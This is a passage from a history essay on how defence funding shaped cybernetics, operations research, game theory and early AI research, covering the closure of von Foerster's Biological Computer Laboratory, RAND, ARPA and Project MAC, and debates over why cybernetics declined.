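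In June 1972 he asked the Air Force again, this time its directorate for electronics, for $99,906 in the name of his colleague Paul Weston, again without success. By August he was paying the BCL's remaining secretary and all its other expenses himself, and he could not yet afford to copy the proposal for Günther. In May 1973 the last government office that had not already refused him told him it did not intend to help.

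The only funding success of these years was small. The POINT Foundation in San Francisco, which Stewart Brand had set up with profits from his *Whole Earth Catalog*, supported a course and book called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, for which von Foerster had requested $16,000.

### The closure

Müller insists that lack of funding alone caused the BCL's decline. An account published by Open Humanities Press gives more weight to a quarrel with the university. In the autumn of 1969, von Foerster led a seminar on heuristics, or methods of discovery, at the students' request. The class produced a *Whole University Catalog* in which people listed their interests, including LSD, sex and "beat the system". An Illinois state senator investigating campus unrest called von Foerster to testify about what the senator considered "dirty, filthy material". Von Foerster later said that only tenure had saved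 his job.

The trouble in Washington had separate causes and had already started, so the scandal does not explain why the Air Force stopped paying. It may well explain why the university did not take over the funding. Universities take a share of research grants for overheads, and Hutchinson reports that the administration had valued the BCL as a "milking cow". Once the grants ended, the university would have had to pay for a laboratory that embarrassed it. A department of electrical engineering also had little use for a group whose work was moving towards the theory of knowledge.

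The way von Foerster ran the BCL also made it difficult for anyone else to take over. Maturana, who worked there as a guest, remembered him as the link between all its studies. Von Foerster understood everybody, but the members did not all understand one another, and there were no BCL meetings.

In the summer of 1974 von Foerster told the head of his department that he would retire. By his account, the man gave an audible sigh of relief. Von Foerster still had twelve graduate students. Over the next two years the BCL wound down, offered its instruments to other laboratories and put its papers in the archives. Wiener had little to do with any of this, since he had died ten years earlier and had refused military funding eleven years before the BCL opened.

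## How defence money built operations research, game theory and early AI

Three other young fields took military money in the same years as the BCL, and all three outlived it. Operations research uses measurement and mathematics to help an organization make better use of what it already has, such as ships, lorries or warehouse stock. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems or understanding speech. When military interest fell, operations researchers could turn to industry and game theorists could work with very little money, but AI researchers had few other sources of funding.

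### Operations research finds a second customer

Operations research began with British radar. In July 1938 a test showed that the new equipment could detect aircraft but that the air force was not getting enough use out of it. The superintendent of the radar station proposed research into how people operated the system, separate from research into its electronics. *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II* (Kjeldsen, 2003) describes the groups that followed as a mix of mathematicians, physicists, biologists and engineers. They analysed what happened in the field and suggested better ways to use existing equipment, rather than inventing weapons.

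In the United States, Vannevar Bush resisted operations research because it required scientists to work beside the officers they advised, and he had designed his wartime organization to keep civilian scientists out of military control. The armed services went ahead anyway. In April 1942 the Navy got an anti-submarine group through a contract between Columbia University and Bush's office, according to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945). Philip Morse, a physicist from MIT, led the group, and half its members were mathematicians. Bush gave in and created an office for operations research in October 1943.

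The Army let its scientists go home after the war, but in 1948 it contracted with Johns Hopkins University for an Operations Research Office. The office had 197 staff by 1960, according to *Operations Research Office/RAC*, a history from INFORMS, the field's American professional society. The Army hoped the university connection would attract academics, although the staff held no academic posts and worked off campus.

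The contract gave these people problems to work on as well as salaries. More than a hundred of them worked in Japan or Korea during the 1950s. Their director, Ellis Johnson, called the Korean War "an excellent laboratory for operations research". They collected data on what destroyed enemy tanks, and they studied air support and propaganda. Some of their models later appeared in open journals. A security clearance could take a year, and new staff could not work on classified problems without one, so Johnson eventually began clearing people at his own risk.

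The Air Force had RAND, which started in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948 and took over the Air Force contract that November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. The Ford Foundation helped with the separation by lending RAND money and guaranteeing a bank loan, which together provided $1 million of working capital. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* adds that the foundation expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify. Even so, RAND worked only for the Air Force until 1956, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing.

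The Air Force also paid for linear programming, the field's most useful piece of mathematics. A plan for a large air force has to coordinate training, maintenance, supply and combat so that crews and equipment are ready at the same time. George Dantzig, a mathematician who had taught Air Force staff to calculate such plans during the war, turned this into a general problem in 1947. The aim is to make a total, such as cost, as small as possible within a list of limits, where the total and the limits depend on each quantity in simple proportion. A company looking for the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses to many shops has the same problem.

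Dantzig's simplex algorithm starts from a plan at one corner of the range of permitted plans and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. The Air Force set up Project SCOOP to develop these methods and the computers to run them. The Berlin airlift of 1948–49 gave the planners a real problem to work on. Weintraub (2016) reports in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* that the airlift took 14 per cent of the Air Force's budget, so the potential savings were large.

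Universities took up operations research quickly. INFORMS credits MIT with the first course, in 1948, and Case Institute of Technology in Ohio with the first degree. The MIT course concentrated on nonmilitary uses. Johns Hopkins had a programme by 1952 and offered a doctorate from 1954. INFORMS's *Time Line for Operations Research, On the Occasion of OR's 50th Anniversary* (2002) dates the formal American profession to 1952, when practitioners founded the Operations Research Society of America and a journal. In 1956, 54 of the society's members came from the Army's office alone.

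The ONR's logistics branch paid for university research. Fred Rigby, who ran its programme, later said that management science, the business-school version of operations research, was "our invention, in quite a real sense". He had an interest in claiming credit, but the military did finance one of the field's main journals, the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*.

Business schools trained people for companies, which gave operations research customers outside the armed forces. A new graduate school of industrial administration at Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh took money from the Ford Foundation, the ONR and the Air Force, and its staff worked out rules for how much stock a company should hold. Morse ran two-week summer courses at MIT for civil servants and people from industry. The National Research Council supported doctoral students and conferences to spread the methods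 outside the military. Ford and General Motors, among others, used Monte Carlo methods, which represent uncertain quantities, such as the time a part spends at a workstation, by drawing random numbers.

Many operations researchers had hoped for more than this. In 1951 Johnson suggested setting up a group at the White House to work on "national political objectives". The historian William Thomas, writing in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), thinks they underrated the managers and consultants who already advised governments and companies. The clearly new thing operations researchers could offer was mathematics, most of which came from outside their field. Thomas sees a strong case that the profession would have lost its vitality without it. Some members disliked the turn to mathematics, and W. N. Jessop complained in 1956 that many papers on linear programming came from "sheer exuberance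 unsullied by any thought of a factual situation".

Military operations research then shrank, although the profession as a whole did not. The Army had begun to lose patience with Johnson's office, partly because classified work from its summer programme for high-school students leaked. The *Washington Post* reported in a headline that 11 "boy scientists" predicted an atomic attack would kill 80 per cent. In 1961 the Army ended the Johns Hopkins contract and moved the work to a new Research Analysis Corporation, but it would not let the corporation work on fundamental, long-range problems. The corporation sold its assets and contracts in 1972.

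The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, attributes the wider retreat to the Vietnam War, criticism from Congress and the armed services' unhappiness with the analysis they received. Factory managers still wanted the cheapest shipping plans. Many of the Army group's former staff went on to do important work in universities, industry and government.

### Game theory at RAND and Princeton

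Game theory began outside military research. John von Neumann proved its first main theorem in a 1928 paper on parlour games. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book for economists. Morgenstern complained in his diaries that economists were uninterested or hostile, but Kjeldsen found no mention there of possible war applications.

The 1928 theorem covers contests between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and an enemy submarine can wait on one of them. If they meet in the north, the convoy loses two ships. If they meet in the south, where help is further away, it loses four. Otherwise it loses none.

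A convoy that always went north would soon find the submarine waiting there, so it should choose at random, going north with some probability *p*. Its expected loss is 2*p* ships if the submarine waits in the north and 4(1 − *p*) if it waits in the south. These are equal when *p* is two-thirds, and the convoy then expects to lose one and a third ships wherever the submarine waits. Similarly, by waiting in the north two-thirds of the time, the submarine can expect to sink one and a third ships whatever the convoy does. Von Neumann proved that the two guarantees always match in any game of this kind with a finite number of choices.

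In the autumn of 1947, Dantzig consulted von Neumann about the Air Force's planning problem, and von Neumann suggested that it was equivalent to solving a two-person game. The convoy wants the smallest number *v* that is at least as large as both 2*p* and 4(1 − *p*), which is a linear programme. The submarine's problem is a second linear programme with the same answer. This connection gave the services a practical reason to support research on games.

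RAND became the main centre for this research in the decade after the war. Most of its first mathematicians came from the Applied Mathematics Panel, which Warren Weaver had run in the later years of the war. Weaver and von Neumann both consulted for RAND, which employed game theorists and held long summer sessions on game theory.

The ONR supported a smaller group at Princeton University. It began as a trial in the summer of 1948 with the mathematician Albert Tucker and two students, Harold Kuhn and David Gale, and the Navy funded it until 1972. Kuhn told Kjeldsen that the money paid for summer salaries, conferences, guests and travel. The work was not secret, Kuhn chose his own questions, and he said the source of the money made no difference from day to day. Kjeldsen does not give the total cost, but these are small expenses.

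The project cannot have taken much of the ONR's budget for mathematical research, because by 1949 nearly 65 per cent of that budget went to Whirlwind, the digital computer that MIT was building for the Navy.

The results were impressive for the amount spent. Tucker, Kuhn and Gale proved that when a linear programme has a best value, its partner problem has the same one, as with the convoy's problem and the submarine's. Kuhn and Tucker then extended part of the theory to problems where the relationships between quantities are not simply proportional. Tucker also supervised John Nash, whose doctoral work on games without binding agreements later won him a Nobel Prize.

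Tucker is best known for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a story he attached to a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at RAND in 1950. In the version in Kjeldsen's encyclopedia entry *Tucker, Albert William*, two people are charged jointly. If both confess, each pays a fine of one unit, and if both deny the charge, they go free. If only one confesses, that person receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed.

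The field's main early book series, *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, consisted almost entirely of papers from these two groups. People at RAND wrote about half of each volume, and authors with ONR contracts wrote the rest.

The historian Philip Mirowski argues that this patronage shaped the theory itself. Two-sided contests with a winner and a loser suited officers who were thinking about the Soviet Union, and Mirowski thinks the focus on them held back other ideas of what a solution could be. Kjeldsen doubts that this did much damage, because Nash, himself a RAND consultant, published a far more general solution as early as 1950. Nash's work is good evidence against the claim that military money stopped people from thinking of alternatives, but it doesn't show how many mathematicians would have worked on other kinds of game, or on other subjects, under a different patron.

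Mina Rees, who ran the mathematics programme at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), had doubted whether mathematicians would take military money in peacetime. She evidently thought Wiener's attitude might be common. Many of her colleagues took the money, perhaps because the ONR asked for so little in return.

### Wiener's objection to the perfect player

Wiener's objections to game theory had little to do with who paid for it. He made them in *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in 1947, before the Navy began to support Tucker's group. He thought von Neumann's player, who is completely intelligent and completely ruthless, was a distortion of how people behave. He also pointed out that, under the theory, games with many players lead to shifting alliances and betrayals, and he used this to argue against the popular belief that free competition keeps a market stable.

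Wiener distrusted mathematics in social science more generally. According to Triclot's summary, he thought its use in political analysis was always scientifically simplistic and politically reactionary. His scientific reasons were that social records cover too short a time to support good statistics, and that studying people changes what they do. He wrote, for example, that an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market.

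Wiener made a more precise objection in a chapter he added in 1961. A player who follows von Neumann's theory assumes a perfect opponent and acts as cautiously as possible. Wiener thought that in war this would usually lead to indecision, often little better than defeat. Napoleon beat the Austrians in Italy partly because he knew how conventional their military thinking was. Nelson took risks against the continental fleets that would have been foolish against a navy as experienced as his own.

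The convoy example supports him. Suppose the submarine has waited in the south on every previous voyage and does so again. A convoy that follows the theory still goes south a third of the time and loses an average of one and a third ships, while one that relies on the record goes north and loses none.

Wiener wanted commanders to use an enemy's past behaviour to predict the next move, much as he had done with the bomber pilot. The drawback, as with the anti-aircraft predictor, is that the submarine's captain may change his mind. Von Neumann's strategy protects the convoy against that by giving a guarantee for the worst case, which is different from the best reply to a predictable enemy. A sensible commander might want either, so Wiener's objection is stronger against mechanical use of the theory than against the theory itself.

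Wiener also borrowed from von Neumann's game theory. In 1948 he proposed a chess-playing machine that would look two or three moves ahead and value each move by assuming the opponent's best reply, much as the theory does. In 1961 he added that such a machine could study its past games and change its valuations, and he reported that a checkers (draughts) program could already learn to beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours.

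### Disappointment and revival

By the late 1950s some operations researchers also doubted that game theory was much use. Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff concluded in a 1957 textbook that "very little has been accomplished by way of applying the theory". Real conflicts often involve more than two sides, and every side can lose. More than twenty years later, George Lindsey told an international conference that direct applications were still rare. He thought the theory had mainly offered some insight into competition and given mathematicians new fields to study.

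Thomas Schelling, an economist who used ideas from game theory to think about nuclear strategy, was disappointed for a similar reason. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) wrote that he had hoped, "I now think mistakenly", to see the theory redirected towards applications in several fields.

Military support continued after enthusiasm faded, and the ONR paid for Tucker's project until 1972, long after the textbook's verdict. The funding kept good mathematicians at work, but their theory still did not fit the decisions officers faced.

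Game theory recovered when economists found uses for it. Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* dates this revival to the 1980s. By then economists were using games in which both sides can gain to study bargaining, auctions and competition among a few large companies. Some may still have had defence grants, but their questions no longer came from military planning.

Biology is a clearer case of a use military planners had not been looking for. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price, working in Britain, used game theory to explain why animals of the same species often settle fights without serious injury. The animals do not need to calculate anything, because a way of fighting spreads if the animals that use it leave more offspring. The explanation therefore did not need the perfectly intelligent player that Wiener had objected to.

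The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science says military funding was significant in game theory's early development, and treats the field's later ability to connect the social, behavioural and biological sciences as a separate question. Later game theorists inherited ideas from RAND and Princeton, so the field's revival does not show that the early money was wasted.

### AI before the large grants

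AI started with private money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer meeting on machine intelligence. He approached Warren Weaver, who again had to judge an untested idea about machines. Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison were sceptical at first, and Morison pushed McCarthy to invite a wider range of people.

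The foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 meeting. This covered summer salaries and expenses for the academics, while companies paid their own researchers. The National Research Council argues that McCarthy would not have got the foundation's attention without Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, a founder of information theory, who joined him in the proposal. The grant was little more than a quarter of what the foundation had given Wiener and Rosenblueth in 1947, though theirs had to last five years.

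The Logic Theorist, the most successful program reported at Dartmouth, already had military funding. Herbert Simon, who taught at Carnegie, became a RAND consultant in 1951 and met Allen Newell there. They wrote the program with J. C. Shaw, a RAND programmer. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but sometimes fail. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work through RAND, including the computer.

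Access to a computer was probably worth more than the salaries. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, computing was expensive and there were few alternatives to military support. Simon and Newell's group at Carnegie continued, still on a modest scale, with Air Force and ONR money until the early 1960s.

Simon was also interested in cybernetics. His colleagues at Carnegie used servomechanisms, the self-correcting devices that Wiener had generalized from, to work out rules for holding inventory. But according to Issues in Science and Technology, Wiener wrote to Simon and Charles Holt in 1954 and bluntly dismissed their economic work. His dismissal fits his low opinion of mathematics in the social sciences, so it need not have been an objection to their sponsors.

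At MIT, AI began in the RLE, the same military-funded laboratory as much of cybernetics. In the late 1950s McCarthy and another young mathematician, Marvin Minsky, made a spoken agreement with its director, Jerome Wiesner. He gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" (a machine for punching computer cards), and they agreed to supervise some of the six mathematics students the laboratory had promised to support.

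Industry seemed a possible second source of funding for AI, but it did not back AI the way it was backing operations research. Researchers from International Business Machines (IBM) had helped to plan the Dartmouth meeting, and the company welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories afterwards. In about 1960, however, an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI. IBM continued some work on chess and checkers.

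### ARPA and Project MAC

Defence funding for computing research grew when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office in 1962. The Defense Department had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to prevent further technological surprises. The office's first head was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers directly, as partners in thinking. The Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, the systems leaders use to follow events and direct their forces. Licklider treated this as a reason to support almost any basic research on computing.

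His office had $15 million in 1965, far more than the ONR was spending on computing. One of its largest commitments was Project MAC at MIT, which started in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. The National Research Council puts the project's annual budget at $2.3 million, of which about a third went to AI. The total averages more than $3 million a year, so the lower figure probably comes from an early year.

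Even on the lower figure, AI at MIT received about $770,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant and about eleven times what Heinz von Foerster later requested from the Air Force for the first year of his question-answering system. ARPA attached few specific objectives to the money.

Much of Project MAC's work was on time-sharing, in which a large computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Sharing one large computer made economic sense because a computer's power rose with the square of its price. By 1964 MIT had 24 terminals across its campus, and the system eventually had 160, of which 30 could be in use at once. A researcher could write, test and correct a program in one sitting, which is a great help when you don't yet know how the program should work.

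ARPA concentrated its AI money on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where McCarthy founded a laboratory in 1963. It later added the Stanford Research Institute. Contracts often ran for several years, so students could rely on support until they finished their doctorates. Newell later said that nothing like this had been "in our wildest imaginings". ARPA was less generous to everyone else, and young researchers who trained at these centres often could not get its money to continue the same work at another university. Many applied the methods they had learned to other kinds of computing instead.

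A handful of officials decided what ARPA funded. The agency did not send proposals to outside reviewers, and a programme manager had to persuade only the head of the office and the agency's director. The BCL had also depended on a few sympathetic officials, but ARPA's arrangement lasted longer. Licklider chose his own successor, and the next heads of the office came from the same circle and shared much of his outlook.

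### Keeping the money after 1969

AI researchers could meet the Mansfield Amendment's demand for a military purpose more easily than the BCL could. Licklider had argued as early as 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command and control. He had supported very general research on that basis, but officials could use the same argument when they later had to show a military purpose.

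Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own formal programme with separate parts, which made it easier for Congress and the Pentagon to examine. According to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but ARPA now asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers felt constrained, and the Council thinks they were partly right.

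The speech programme that Roberts started in 1971 is a good example of the new approach. He committed $3 million a year for five years to building systems that could understand continuous speech. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but an advisory group that included Newell and Licklider recommended 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie's HARPY system came closest to meeting the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the results, and some ARPA managers judged the programme a failure. ARPA cancelled the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned.

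By then industry could keep some of the work going. IBM continued its own speech research. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie during the programme, joined IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The Bakers still relied partly on government contracts, and ARPA, renamed DARPA, returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984.

Robotics did worse. In 1973 the British applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for his government's research council, and a Pentagon panel then raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money from robots to research with a defined mission, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers had built the mobile robot Shakey. The AI researcher Saul Amarel later denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States. The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA's own impatience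 may have been enough to cause the shift in funding.

AI research eventually got more money by taking on more directly military work. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion over ten years. Its three demonstration projects were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. By 1988 more than two-thirds of the spending was for applied work, and defence agencies funded 95 per cent of that applied work.

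Philip Morrison predicted that military contracts would come to name specific weapon problems, and that is a fair description of what happened to AI in the 1980s.

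## Whether the refusal caused the decline of cybernetics

By the late 1980s AI was receiving hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal money, while cybernetics had almost disappeared from American universities. Wiener's turn away from military research in 1947 is one possible cause of the difference, but it is hard to assess because writers date the decline anywhere from the early 1950s to the late 1970s and are often describing different events.

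### What declined

The founding group broke up first. Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped attending the Macy conferences by 1951, and the last one took place in 1953. Malapi-Nelson (2015) considers classical cybernetics dead by 1954 in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a philosophy dissertation on the collapse of the field. On this strict definition, the BCL was a different project that kept the old name.

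Laboratories and places for students disappeared about twenty years later. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that the field slowly dissolved during the 1970s, which fits the closure of the BCL. The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s. Its former president Stuart Umpleby, a BCL graduate, reports that it usually had fewer than 400 members. According to his *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), membership fell to about a hundred after the society decided in 1987 to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. This branch of the field treats the observer as part of the system under study.

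The name "cybernetics" faded at about the same time. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, writes that it had dropped out of public discussion by the 1970s and slowly vanished from university courses. It survives in a few places, including a new School of Cybernetics in Australia and an engineers' society for "Systems, Man, and Cybernetics".

The ideas of cybernetics did much better. Wiener's work on control became part of electrical engineering, and neural networks, which descend from McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, are now the main method in AI. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded much of the theory of machine learning, were students of a leading Soviet researcher in cybernetics. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) recounts that the Soviet Academy of Sciences published Vapnik and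 Chervonenkis's best-known paper in its control section after the statistics section had turned it down. It also describes new research on predictions that change what they predict. For example, if an app tells every driver that a road is clear, the road fills up. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, though few who study it would call themselves cyberneticians.

Wiener's refusal therefore cannot have destroyed the ideas of cybernetics, but it might have helped to break up the founding group, close the laboratories or end the use of the name.

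### The causal claim

Most writers who blame the refusal do so in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Wiener's refusal reduced the money available for cybernetics.
2. No other patron made up the loss.
3. AI and other rival fields grew because they had defence money.
4. With similar money, cybernetics would have held together.

Wiener's example does not seem to have discouraged his colleagues from taking military money. Michael Arbib, a research assistant in McCulloch's group at MIT, remembered "lots of money around" from the Navy and other agencies (interview quoted in Alwis, 2023, *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective*). The BCL was equally willing to take military money.

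Wiener may also have alienated funders. Malapi-Nelson reports that during the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s, officials were suspicious of his refusal and his friendly relations with Soviet scientists, and some writers count this among the reasons cybernetics fell out of favour. The suspicion may well have harmed Wiener himself, but all three armed services were paying for cybernetic research by the end of that decade. Soviet enthusiasm for the subject later helped it in Washington, and a National Science Foundation grant helped the American Society for Cybernetics start a journal.

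The field did lose whatever funding Wiener might have raised himself. As a famous mathematician at MIT, he could probably have persuaded the armed services to fund a large laboratory. But he also disliked administration, so his refusal explains only part of why he never ran one.

Wiener may also have lost influence over how officials spent their money. According to John McCarthy, J. C. R. Licklider sat on the Air Force's scientific advisory board around 1960 and complained that the services were building large command systems without paying for the basic science behind them. ARPA responded by offering him an office and a budget. Wiener could hardly have sat on such a board after 1947. This loss of influence seems a better argument for the first step than any missing grant, although Wiener thought so little of large-scale science that he might have used the seat to argue against the spending.

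The second step is wrong for the 1950s and 1960s, when other cyberneticians were taking military money that Wiener would not seek. It is nearly right for the years after 1970, when the BCL could not find a patron to replace the Air Force, but by then the field was losing military funding it had previously accepted. If the BCL had followed Wiener's example from the start, it would have been smaller, but the Air Force could not have closed it by withdrawing grants.

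### Did AI take the money?

In a 2010 passage that Rodemann and Bailie quote, Peter Cariani blames the decline of cybernetics on the AI researchers who worked with symbols and rules. He writes that by the mid-1960s they had gained control of the channels for national research money and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". In his view, this destroyed work on self-organizing systems, neural networks and adaptive machines.

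The BCL does not fit this chronology, because it still had five military awards in April 1968. Its funding came from a different part of the Defense Department than the ARPA office that paid for most AI, so AI researchers close to ARPA could not simply cancel it.

McCarthy also remembered the AI money as new. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field, he credited AI's good fortune to Licklider and to ARPA, which had new funds just as AI researchers were ready to apply for them. Physicists and other established scientists had little say in who received the money. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if he and his colleagues had needed to persuade committees of these scientists to fund it through the NSF. European AI researchers, he wrote, had long depended on what little money the older sciences left them.

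McCarthy's account supports the third step as far as AI is concerned. He had an interest in denying that AI grew at anyone else's expense, but ARPA's computing office did begin with its own budget in 1962, so defence money could make AI grow quickly without shrinking cybernetics.

Cariani has a stronger case on neural networks. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to recognize patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple versions of such networks could not do.

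The easiest case to check is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each either on or off. The inputs have strengths *a* and *b*, and the neuron fires when the total strength of the inputs that are on reaches a threshold *t*. Suppose we want it to fire only when exactly one input is on. Then *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*, and *t* must be above zero so that the neuron doesn't fire when both inputs are off. But *a* + *b* is then at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the neuron also fires when both are on, whatever strengths we choose. A network with another layer of neurons can do this, but in 1969 researchers had no generally accepted way to train one.

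The Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics* blames the book for stopping most work on neural computing for fifteen years. It also quotes a later interview in which Papert admitted to some hostility behind the research. He thought misguided projects were using up funds and effort, and added that "money was at stake". The interview is good evidence of a motive, but the proofs were correct regardless.

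Malapi-Nelson objects to blaming *Perceptrons* for the decline, arguing that cybernetics was already dead by 1969 and that neural networks were only one part of it. The first objection depends on his early date for the end of cybernetics. If the decline means the loss of laboratories and students, the book came out just as the BCL's troubles were starting. But those troubles began with changes inside the Air Force, so the book explains the loss of neural-network research better than it explains the closure of the BCL.

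Money also affected who could use a computer. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Out of Control* (1994) that cyberneticians needed long, exploratory sessions at a machine, and that the people guarding the large computers of the time would not allow them. Scrivener's *What Ever Happened to Cybernetics?* (2003) quotes this as one of Kelly's three explanations for the field's death, along with the loss of funds to AI and the turn to second-order cybernetics. MIT's AI researchers had such sessions on a time-sharing system that ARPA paid for. Cyberneticians with similar access might have tested more of their ideas, but many preferred to build special machines. McCarthy wrote that Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought of intelligence as a matter of writing programs.

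### Would money have held the field together?

The founding group started to come apart while the Macy Foundation was still paying for its meetings. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, a member from the start, had hoped that cybernetics would give the sciences a common language. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the American Society for Cybernetics in the late 1960s. Umpleby wonders whether it had ever come together, since people stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. He counts about four traditions among the founders:

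- Turing's and von Neumann's work led to computer science and AI.
- Wiener's became part of electrical engineering.
- McCulloch's led to second-order cybernetics.
- Mead and her colleague Gregory Bateson worked in the social sciences, including family therapy.

A bigger budget might have paid for all four without giving their members more reason to work together. The BCL had plenty of money for a decade, and its members still did not all understand one another.

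David Auerbach blames the decline of cybernetics on the vagueness of its programme. In his review of Kline's book for Issues in Science and Technology, he contrasts that programme with the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon ignored what a message means and measured only how much uncertainty it removes. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, each toss carries an average of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. An engineer can therefore hope to record a thousand of these tosses in about 470 binary digits, whatever heads stands for.

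Auerbach thinks that Wiener's picture of an organism exchanging information with its surroundings has never been made as precise as Shannon's theory. That is a fair description of the picture but a little unfair to Wiener, whose theory of prediction was as exact as anything in Shannon. Engineers adopted that theory as part of engineering. Other departments could take over the parts of cybernetics that were easiest to use, while the more speculative parts kept the name.

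Universities also trained too few people in cybernetics. According to Umpleby, a few American universities set up programmes, but the programmes usually closed when their founders retired or died. Established departments often saw a subject that crossed their boundaries as a threat. A student who wanted to work on feedback in the nervous system would be safer taking a degree in physiology, and would then need to impress physiologists to get a job. Operations research, which was no older, had degree programmes and a place in business schools by the 1950s.

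According to Auerbach's review, Kline thinks cybernetics died out because its champions died and younger researchers were less sympathetic. Wiener died in 1964, and McCulloch and Pitts both died in 1969. But the founders of every field die, and the shortage of degree programmes explains a good part of why these left so few successors. Umpleby adds that later researchers, such as those studying complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, reinvented key ideas because nobody had taught them the old ones.

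More money could have helped here only if it had paid for permanent posts and courses. Research grants did nearly the opposite at the BCL by freeing the staff from teaching. ARPA's long contracts for AI were in between, and a similar arrangement for cybernetics might have produced enough young professors to keep the name in use. This makes the fourth step plausible for the name and the laboratories, but much less so for the unity Mead had wanted.

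Exaggeration also did some harm. The press promoted cybernetics as the science of the future, and Wiener kept trying to calm the excitement. He warned in *Cybernetics* that some of his friends had "considerable, and I think false, hopes" for what it could do for society. Patrons and students who expect too much are likely to leave disappointed. But AI researchers made large promises too, and their field survived the disappointments of the 1970s, so exaggeration alone is not enough to end a field that still has a patron and students.

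Malapi-Nelson looks for the cause of the decline in the theory itself. Ross Ashby described the subject of cybernetics as all possible machines, whether or not anyone had built them, and applied the idea to learning and adaptation. Von Neumann studied McCulloch and Pitts's networks as a model of the brain, found serious limits in them, and moved on to machines that could reproduce themselves. Malapi-Nelson thinks that Ashby and von Neumann, while trying to advance cybernetics, exposed tensions in its idea of a machine, and that the field could not resolve them.

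Doubts about the field's foundations may explain why von Neumann lost interest, but they explain the closure of laboratories less convincingly, since scientists often work for decades on unsettled foundations. Von Neumann sent Wiener his doubts about neural networks in 1946, before Wiener had named the field, and cybernetics gained most of its popularity afterwards. Neural networks have also proved far more useful than their critics of the 1940s and 1960s expected.

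### The break with McCulloch and Pitts

Wiener's quarrel with McCulloch and Pitts probably did more direct damage to research than his refusal. In 1951 McCulloch and several colleagues offered to join MIT as a group. McCulloch gave up a full professorship to become a research associate with a modest apartment in Cambridge. Pitts was already working with Wiener there and, with his encouragement, was writing a thesis of several hundred pages on three-dimensional networks of randomly connected nerve cells, which would resemble a real brain more closely than the neat switches of the 1943 paper.

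Pitts and his friend Jerome Lettvin were delighted with their prospects and sent Wiener a letter in mock-heroic language. Wiener telegraphed a colleague, asking that they be told that "all connection between me and your projects" was permanently over. At first McCulloch, Pitts and Lettvin thought it was one of his passing crises, but he never made up with them.

Why Wiener did this is still disputed. Alwis reports that he wrote to the president of MIT with a list of complaints, including an alleged misallocation of research funds. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who relied partly on Lettvin, trace it instead to Wiener's wife, Margaret. By their account, she disapproved of McCulloch's bohemian household and falsely told Wiener that some of the young men around McCulloch had seduced their daughter while she was staying there. Arturo Rosenblueth was present when Margaret said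 this and told Lettvin about it some ten years later.

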